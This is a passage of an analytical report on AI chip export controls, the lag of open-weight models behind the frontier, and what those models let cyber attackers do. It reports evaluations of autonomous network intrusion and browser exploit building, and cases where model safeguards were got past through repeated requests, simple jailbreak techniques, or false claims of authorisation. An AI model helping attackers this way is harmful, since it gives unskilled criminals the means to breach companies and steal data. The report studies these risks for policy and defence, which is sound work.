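Even on cautious estimates, the number of chips needed to train a given model falls quickly. Suppose a model takes 50,000 GPUs to train in January 2027. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a run of the same length would take about 1,400 of the same chips in January 2029 and 230 in January 2030. If it falls threefold a year, the bottom of the range that Barnett cites, the run would take about 1,900 in January 2030.

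This is a problem for any control that sets a limit on chips. If the data-centre threshold in the American rule of November 2026 stays the same and training efficiency improves sixfold in a year, a data centre just below the threshold can do work that would have needed six times as many chips the year before. A fixed limit could still keep Chinese companies away from the frontier, because the frontier moves too. But officials would have to lower the limit every year to keep those companies from reaching a fixed capability. Barnett expects limits on computing power to become unworkable eventually, for instance if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

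### Released models can get more dangerous

People find ways to do more with a model after its developer publishes it, even though the published weights stay the same. The formula leaves out these later improvements.

Users can make a released model more capable by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning can remove refusals and add skill in a narrow field, and the examples can come from stronger models built after the developer released the weights. Users can also connect the model to better software, such as an agent program that lets it run code, check the results and try again. Most people who improve these programs are building ordinary products, so attackers get the improvements without having to develop them.

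Giving a model more time to reason can also improve its performance substantially. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 points on a general index with extended reasoning and 41 without it. Anthropic had trained that model to use the extra time, so an older model might gain less.

In the example, with a four-month lag, an open-weight model published in March 2027 is two months' progress short of the dangerous level. If new tools and fine-tuning add the equivalent of three months' progress by the summer, it passes that level without anyone releasing a new model. Its developer may have tested it properly in March and correctly found it safe. With a longer lag, the model would start further below the dangerous level, but it would still improve after release.

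Barnett accordingly counts a model as dangerous if others could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, whatever it can do on release, and considers releasing such a model almost impossible to reverse. Toner worries about sudden jumps, in which a new technique makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such a jump would also undermine her proposal to use the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences. Tools can presumably improve an old model only so much, and the same tools improve new models too. They make the models attackers can download more capable without necessarily bringing them closer to the frontier.

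### When the argument fails

The calculation above compares constant lags of four and eight months. Technology denial could do better by making the lag grow. If *L* increases by half a month every month, open-weight models improve at half the leader's pace. If it increases by a full month every month, they stop improving and never reach the dangerous level unless they already have.

Ho and colleagues estimate that with a fixed amount of training computation, better methods alone raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 at the frontier. A rival denied any growth in computing power would therefore keep improving at a little over half the leader's speed. If it started four months behind in January 2027, its open-weight models would pass the dangerous level in August of that year instead of May. By January 2029 they would be beyond that level by about nine months of progress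 at the leader's pace, instead of 20. Extending the lag once, to eight months, would reduce this far less. The 0.3 estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, and a shortage of chips might also slow the discovery of new methods.

Open-weight models have so far stayed within months of the frontier, despite China's large disadvantage in hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even if Chinese models fell further behind, releases from other countries would still limit how far open-weight models lag the frontier.

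The argument is also weaker for capabilities that take a lot of computing power to use. Some models do much better when they can work on a problem for a long time, and Barnett notes that if dangerous performance requires enough computing power, only large clusters could achieve it. Falling prices would weaken this protection. An operation that cost $1 million to run would cost about $6,000 two years later at Epoch AI's rate, but still $360,000 at Zhu's. At Zhu's rate, lone attackers might be unable to afford it for years, but a ransomware gang might be able to sooner.

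Defenders may also be able to raise the dangerous level, *D*, because it depends on the target as well as the model. A capability that can break into today's power grid may be useless against a better-protected one. If defences improve as fast as *F*(*t* − *L*), the margin never opens up. Some people have argued to Toner that the frontier is what counts after all, because the best models can defend against anything weaker. She thinks this works to some extent in some cases. Pilz and colleagues expect it to work better in cybersecurity, where a stronger model can find flaws before a weaker one exploits them, than in biology. They warn that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one.

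If models reached a point where further improvement added nothing to a particular kind of attack, the danger from that attack would stop growing. Followers would then catch up in that field, even if the leader stayed well ahead in others.

None of these exceptions helps if the leading country gains its lead by advancing faster, because that raises *F*. Suppose that from January 2027 the leader improves at twice its former pace and the lag grows from four months to eight. Open-weight models then pass the dangerous level in September 2027 rather than May, but improve at the doubled pace afterwards. By January 2029 they are beyond that level by the equivalent of 32 months of progress at the old pace, compared with 20 if the leader had not sped up. Although the lag is twice as long, the accumulated excess is 28 per cent larger.

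That result depends on followers speeding up too, which they might do by copying the leader's methods or training on its models' answers. If they kept to their old pace, the lag would reach 14 months by January 2029, but criminals could download the same models as if the leader had never sped up.

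## How far behind are the models anyone can download?

The examples above used lags of four and eight months, and most estimates for 2026 fall between the two. On general tests, the best open-weight model trails the best closed one by roughly two to eight months, depending on who measures and when. On hacking tests, it trails by about four to seven months.

All these estimates measure past lags. A tester takes an open-weight model, finds the first closed model that did as well, and counts the time between the two. Defenders would rather know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until it happens. If a closed model makes an unusual jump, the measured lag doesn't change right away. The jump shows up only later, if months pass without an open-weight match.

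### General capability

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared models on a benchmark index that keeps the same scale over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The frontier stood at 368.

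Measuring the lag on the day an open-weight model is released gives the shortest figure. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since because no better open-weight model has appeared.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its own capabilities index and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must have a strictly higher central score. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average since January 2023 at three months.

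The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a longer lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, and judged it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI borrows its method from school testing. It assigns each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

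*pᵢⱼ* = σ(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, with equal weight for hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the resulting scale V4 Pro had 800 points and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day before it, had 1,260. With a gap that size, GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving any given task.

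Two months later the Chinese company Z.ai published a better model, GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, a lag of six months.

### Hacking

The most detailed study of hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks in fields such as reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. The tasks range from 18 that suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge to eight that require at least ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

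AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks, where they had to string many steps together into a complete attack. One network has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled at about the point Opus 4.5 had reached, which is a lag of nearly seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was never at the cyber frontier. AISI trusts these results less because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall either from lacking the hacking skill for the next step or from losing track of a long plan.

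The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full run at a network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

CAISI agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. CAISI's figures therefore put open-weight models closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the hacking scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier, a longer lag than the four months Epoch AI gives for general ability. So it remains unclear whether hacking ability reaches the public sooner or later than other abilities.

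Anthropic's researchers describe a faster spread. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, can build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. But the two models may still differ widely in how often they succeed, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3.

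| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
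| AISI | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, and included some that developers can't study in advance. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60, and on a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles they scored 46 and 63. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus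 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private software test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

Developers may be tuning their models to the well-known tests, either on purpose or by training on many similar problems. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, and warns that its four-month estimate may therefore be too short. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in the comparison, suspected in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 had been tuned this way. Some public tests are also now too easy to show which models are better. On one school mathematics competition, GLM-5.2 scored 98 per cent and Mythos Preview 95, though Mythos Preview is far ahead on the harder tests of software and hacking.

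An attacker's target is rarely in a benchmark, so the longer lags on private tests are probably the better guide to what attackers get.

Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. Testers usually put less effort into getting the most out of an open-weight model than a determined user would. AISI made no special attempt to do so, and thinks it slightly underestimated these models as a result. When CAISI left out an instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent. CAISI also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account has to work around those safeguards, so for that person the practical gap between closed and open-weight models is smaller than the measured one.

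The measured gap also depends on the starting date. It is usually counted from when a company releases a closed model, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same score earlier in private. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners in April, so an index of publicly available models leaves it out. The right date depends on the purpose. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview could start work in April, while everyone else had to wait for a public model of similar strength.

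The lag is longer for someone without access to rented servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

The gap in general ability shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average gap rose from three months to four, but the first figure covers almost three years and the second only five months. In index points, the gap went from about 7 to 8, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 around the second figure. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between April and June 2026 because one good Chinese model came out. Raschka's release-day lags were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that scores each generation of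 models against the best of its own era, rated DeepSeek V3 almost level with GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, makes a stronger case that the gap is narrowing in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It uses data from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months, and finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That is hard to believe, because their developers learn so much from the closed models, and their progress should slow as they have less left to copy.

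For hacking, AISI did find that the lag had narrowed, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. But in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Neither open-weight model in the study had matched them, and AISI says its result does not predict how soon one will. CAISI's July figures suggest how large the gap was. On a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview 57. Epoch AI's October figure of a six- to seven-month lag might mean that open-weight models are taking longer to match this jump than they took to match earlier ones, but it might equally reflect a different set of tests.

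### How much of the lag comes from chip controls?

Epoch AI's series starts in January 2023, after the controls had begun, so it doesn't allow a clean before-and-after comparison. The open-weight lag in the first two years is also weak evidence about China. In the timeline of key releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, all but one of the releases up to July 2024 were American or French, while ten of the eleven between December 2024 and August 2026 were Chinese.

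China has less computing power than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The controls must explain part of that difference, but American companies also have far more money to spend on data centres and would probably have bought more chips anyway.

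Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and that DeepSeek V3.2, a year later, took 4.2 × 10²⁴, only about a quarter more. Yet V3.2 scored 13 points higher on Epoch AI's index, more than the whole gap between open-weight and closed models. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the computation, although Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. We would expect this pattern if a shortage of chips kept Chinese training runs small and better methods, including distillation, made up most of the difference.

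Small training runs are weak evidence of a chip shortage, though. OpenAI has plenty of chips, but training its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly as many as the Chinese models of 2025. Companies that publish their models' weights have a reason to keep the models small, because they want customers to be able to afford to run them.

Export controls don't limit Amazon's supply of chips, yet its model Ergo is six months behind, twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lag of several months can therefore occur without chip controls, and it may be normal for any developer outside the few leading companies.

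Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that a developer whose training computation never grows falls more than five months further behind every year. By that rough measure, if the controls had frozen Chinese training runs in late 2022, Chinese models would now trail by nearly two years, but they trail by three to eight months. DeepSeek's runs did stay almost the same size during 2025, yet the general lag grew by far less than five months. Either methods improved faster than Ho and colleagues' central estimate, or DeepSeek gained a good deal from work that others had already done.

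Distillation could explain why the lag is so steady. A developer that relies on it has to wait for a stronger model to appear, then spend some months collecting its answers, training and testing. It would trail by a similar interval however many chips it had, provided it had enough to do this work. Chinese researchers have also found important methods of their own, and none of these measurements separates the effect of those methods from the effect of distillation. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that the gap will depend more on economics than on ability in the long run, and suggests that closed companies may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A company short of chips can serve fewer users and would get less feedback, which could make the controls matter more than they have so far.

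The H200 chips that Nvidia sold to China in 2026 may eventually provide a better test. If computing power is the main constraint, Chinese models trained on those chips should get closer to the leading models, then fall further behind again if shipments do not resume. For now, the reasonable guess is that the controls delayed Chinese developers by some months, and that the developers have made up much of that time by other means.

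### The lag without Chinese models

On Raschka's figures, if every Chinese open-weight model vanished, the best remaining model would be Ergo, and the general lag would grow from about three months to about six. Holding China back could therefore add at most about three months of delay, or less if a developer in a third country had published something better than Ergo.

Getting even that far would require very broad success. *Red Lines* (2026), a US think-tank report, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models, and the lag depends on the best of them.

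The limit also changes a lot over time. Raschka did the calculation when Ergo was two days old. In late May 2026, the best-known American open-weight model was gpt-oss-120b, from the previous August. OpenAI's o1 had beaten its score on Epoch AI's index by December 2024, so gpt-oss-120b was at least 17 months behind, while the best Chinese model was four to six months behind. Google had published a newer open-weight model, Gemma 4, but Epoch AI's data include no index score for it. If Gemma 4 was no better than gpt-oss-120b, removing the Chinese models in May would have added most of a year to the lag.

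American companies also publish weights partly because Chinese ones do. Mozilla reports that a major American developer returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, when Chinese models dominated the field. Without Chinese competition, Amazon might have kept Ergo private or put less into it, and the lag would be longer than six months. But the businesses that now use Chinese models would still want something they could run themselves, and an American company might have served them sooner. These estimates also cover only general ability, and nobody has yet published a comparable estimate of Ergo's lag in hacking.

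If all Chinese developers stopped publishing tomorrow, people, including attackers, would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag behind closed models would grow by a day every day until someone else published a better model. Closed models reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on about 1 September 2026. If American open-weight models stay 177 days behind closed ones, one of them will reach that level in late February 2027.

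## What do available models let cyber attackers do?

A model six months behind the frontier is about as dangerous as frontier models were six months ago. In hacking, models that far behind can now help criminals. In tests during 2026, an open-weight model took over a small, badly defended company network without human help, and another built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Similar attacks on Chrome failed. OpenAI's newest models broke into a harder network late in the year, but so far only OpenAI's models have been tested on it.

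### The Kimi K3 assessment

Two government testing bodies, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026, days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of work, one of which is developing exploits, or working attacks that take advantage of a flaw in software. The test for this, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to the news site TechInformed, it grades 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, all of it from the earlier stages. It achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20.

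The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, in which GLM-5.2 had stalled at step 11. The model starts with access to the network and must move through it to steal the company's data. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

On an average run, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 but probably did less than half of the work, because TechInformed notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

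A model can take over a network yet fail on all 41 browser flaws because the targets differ in difficulty. Google has put great effort into making Chrome hard to attack, while AISI built The Last Ones with a route for the attacker to find. A criminal can choose the easier kind of target. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, once someone directs it and gives it a way in.

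Real networks can be harder to attack than this one. The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The test may also have understated what Kimi K3 can do. The testers stopped each run at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. The model's hosting setup also limited the testers to a few tests, so their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

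One success in ten attempts is a very rough measure of reliability. It is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate is 10 per cent, an attacker needs seven independent attempts for a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, because

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

Seven attempts would cost $700 at $100 a run, which is more than AISI's figure for either GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Failed attempts against a single company might alert someone, but a ransomware gang usually doesn't mind which company pays. If it had a way into a hundred networks as weak as the simulated one, it could try each of them once and expect about ten successes. A low success rate therefore protects any one company much better than it protects companies in general.

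Kimi K3's safeguards did not hinder any of this, and those of other open-weight models have been little more effective. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's narrow hacking tasks, but complied after a few repeated requests. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the techniques and competes with GLM-5.3's maker, so the size of that difference should be treated with some caution. However, the government results also suggest that the Chinese models' safeguards are weak.

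### From April to July

No model had completed The Last Ones before Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that it finished the network in three of ten attempts. Only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, but the weights of Kimi K3, which could also finish the network, were due to be available for anyone to download by 27 July, about 111 days after the Mythos announcement.

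| Model | Who could use it | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Public, closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April) | Selected partners | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Anyone, open-weight | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Anyone, open-weight | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models in the July comparison | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two public models |

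That interval understates how far Kimi K3 was behind Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten, which could easily happen with equally good models, but their averages of 17 and 22 steps suggest a real difference. Kimi K3's average was about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months old. According to the news site The Decoder, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the network in six of ten attempts, so the closed model had become more reliable before any open-weight model completed the network once.

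For an attacker, a model's average performance matters less than whether it ever succeeds at a price worth paying, so the shorter interval is the relevant one. The public could already use such models before Kimi K3. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed The Last Ones, though with their safeguards switched off for the test. Kimi K3 was new in offering the ability without working safeguards and, once its weights were released, without a developer who could cut off access.

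If the open-weight lag had been eight months, the same event would have happened in early December instead of July. Small companies would have had more than four extra months to improve their security before facing the same model.

### A harder network

Meanwhile, the best closed models could break into harder targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

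Runs were typically slow but cheap, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

This was still easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

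AISI has published no result for an open-weight model on Zero Energy, but there is some indirect evidence about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically to find software flaws. Z.ai's own tests at launch put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but behind at turning flaws into exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, so GLM-5.3 probably wouldn't have either.

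In late 2026, the frontier's advantage over open-weight models matters a great deal to an organisation with a hardened network but very little to a small firm with a weak one. Technology denial could help protect hardened networks, which are typical targets for a rival state's intelligence services, because the rival's developers may lack models that can break into them. A ransomware gang can make money from weaker targets without GPT-6.2 Astra, so keeping such a model from China would do little to hinder the gang.

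### Working attacks on Firefox

In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could attack software that people actually use rather than a simulated network. When Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixes a security flaw, the fix becomes public before users receive the update. During that gap, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw in the version people are still using. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, so few attackers could do it.

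*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each came out. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. Firefox has about 200 million users.

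The cost of $1,000 per version covers only the computing done once everything was set up. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment for the model to work in. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions, which is a better guide to what a newcomer might pay for a first set of attacks. Someone who had already done the preparation would pay closer to $1,000 for the next. An organised gang could afford either sum, and many individuals could afford the lower one.

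Two results limit what the experiment implies. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. They also spent around $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome, without success. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because the attacks might work with better instructions or with a stronger open-weight model than GLM-5.3. Early scores suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a few days after the study, may be such a model.

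A closed model had done comparable work a few months earlier. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox security fixes, and had also taken full control of Windows in 8 of 21 cases, where it could not see the source code. Its success rate of 44 per cent per fix may look worse than GLM-5.3's six out of six, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted fixes and Epoch AI counted versions of the browser, and a version often arrives with several fixes. If a model can exploit any given fix with probability 8/18, and five usable fixes are waiting, its chance of exploiting at least one is

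1 − (10/18)⁵ ≈ 0.95,

provided that the attempts are independent. An attacker needs only one, so a model can be unreliable on individual flaws and still reliably break a browser.

The researchers presented the task as a security exercise. Neither Z.ai nor any other company that ran GLM-5.3 for them refused a request, and as far as the researchers could tell, no request triggered a safeguard.

### Recorded attacks

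Tests of what a model can do when experts use it don't show which models criminals and spies use. The best-documented attacks so far have involved closed American models.

The Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the clearest case of a state using an available model for cyberattacks. The hackers presumably had access to any Chinese model they wanted, so their choice of Claude suggests they thought a better tool was worth the risk of working on an American company's servers.

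A second case involves a far less capable attacker. In June 2026 the security researchers at OALABS described a lone hacker who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that he was a young man in Addis Ababa whose security habits were so poor that he edited his CV on the server he used for his attacks. He often gave only vague instructions, and Claude did the rest, from identifying weaknesses to collecting the data. This is the kind of uplift that matters most for misuse, because the model provided skill that the attacker seems to have lacked. The size of the uplift is uncertain, since no one knows what he would have managed with older tools.

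The models rarely objected. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker claimed his work was authorised, and he eventually got what he wanted every time.

Uren thinks the same man could now get as much automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could run on his own machine. No one seems to have checked this for Qwen 3.6, but AISI's tests support the general point. On AISI's simulated networks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, one of the two models he used. So since June, anyone has been able to download a model with roughly the hacking ability that helped a low-skilled attacker get into 14 companies. The open-weight models were also cheaper in AISI's tests. On tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek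 V4 Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Forum talk is weaker evidence of misuse than a break-in, but it came within ten days of the model's release.

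### Why the record favours closed models

The best-documented cases may involve closed models partly because their developers can see what users do. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private server, investigators have to rely on other traces, such as the victim's logs, which may not show whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one.

Counts of documented cases can be misleading if investigators identify some types of model more often than others. Suppose attackers carry out 100 campaigns with closed models and 100 with open-weight ones, and investigators identify the model in 20 per cent of the first group but only 2 per cent of the second. They would document 20 cases with closed models and two with open-weight models, so attackers would appear to use closed models ten times as often even though they use both equally.

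The Addis Ababa case is less open to this objection. According to Uren, OALABS learned of the attacks from a copy of the hacker's working files, not from Anthropic or OpenAI. Such files would probably have shown the use of an open-weight model too. This is only one case, but it suggests that at least some criminals really preferred closed models when those were clearly better. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out in late 2025. Kimi K2.5, which followed in January, did well on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

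No break-in using GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 has been well documented, but this is weak evidence that such break-ins are rare, because we would expect to see few of them even if they were common.

### What this means for technology denial

The Addis Ababa break-ins, like the Chinese campaign, relied on models that American companies ran themselves. A longer American lead would not have prevented them, and outpacing China makes those models more powerful.

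The earlier calculation of misuse potential assumed that attackers rely on open-weight models, with capability *F*(*t* − *L*). To allow for closed models, let *G*(*t*) be the capability that an attacker can get out of them at date *t* in spite of their safeguards. An attacker who can use either kind has

the larger of *F*(*t* − *L*) and *G*(*t*).

Suppose open-weight models are four months behind the frontier, and closed models' safeguards are weak enough that attackers get as much help from them as they would from an unrestricted model three months behind. Lengthening the open-weight lag to eight months then doesn't affect attackers, because they already get more help from closed models. Now suppose developers improve their safeguards until attackers get only as much help from closed models as they would from an unrestricted model ten months behind. Attackers then switch to open-weight models,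 so extending the open-weight lag from four months to eight sets them back by four months.

Chip controls therefore reduce cybercrime more when American models are hard to misuse, and better safeguards on those models help less if attackers can use a good open-weight model instead.

The attacks of 2025 look like the first situation, and things have since moved towards the second. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a persistent attacker may invent methods that they don't include. Still, if the closed models are getting harder to misuse while GLM-5.3 builds browser exploits without refusing, attackers have more reason than before to switch models.

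### What detection can and cannot do

Closed access let Anthropic notice the Chinese campaign and act on it. It also gives the leading country some intelligence, because an American company can learn whom a rival's spies are targeting and how they operate when they work through its servers.

If chip controls keep Chinese models clearly worse, Chinese state hackers have a reason to keep using American ones, where the developers may catch them. If Chinese models become as good, the hackers can switch to those, and American developers won't see what they do. This is an argument for holding China back, but it depends on American developers catching a good share of the misuse on their own servers.

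The Addis Ababa case is discouraging on that point, because the attacker took few precautions and still drew only ten flags in more than 1,000 sessions, or at most 1 per cent. Uren's explanation is that legitimate security work looks the same as crime unless one knows who is doing it and whether they have permission. Companies hire people to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, so a single request to write an exploit could come from one of these testers or from a thief.

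Developers have two ways to deal with this problem. One is to block more requests. Anthropic says it expects Claude Fable 5 to refuse high-risk activities such as hacking and penetration testing, even though professionals do them every day, until the company can better restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate. This stops some criminals but also blocks some defenders, who may then turn to open-weight models.

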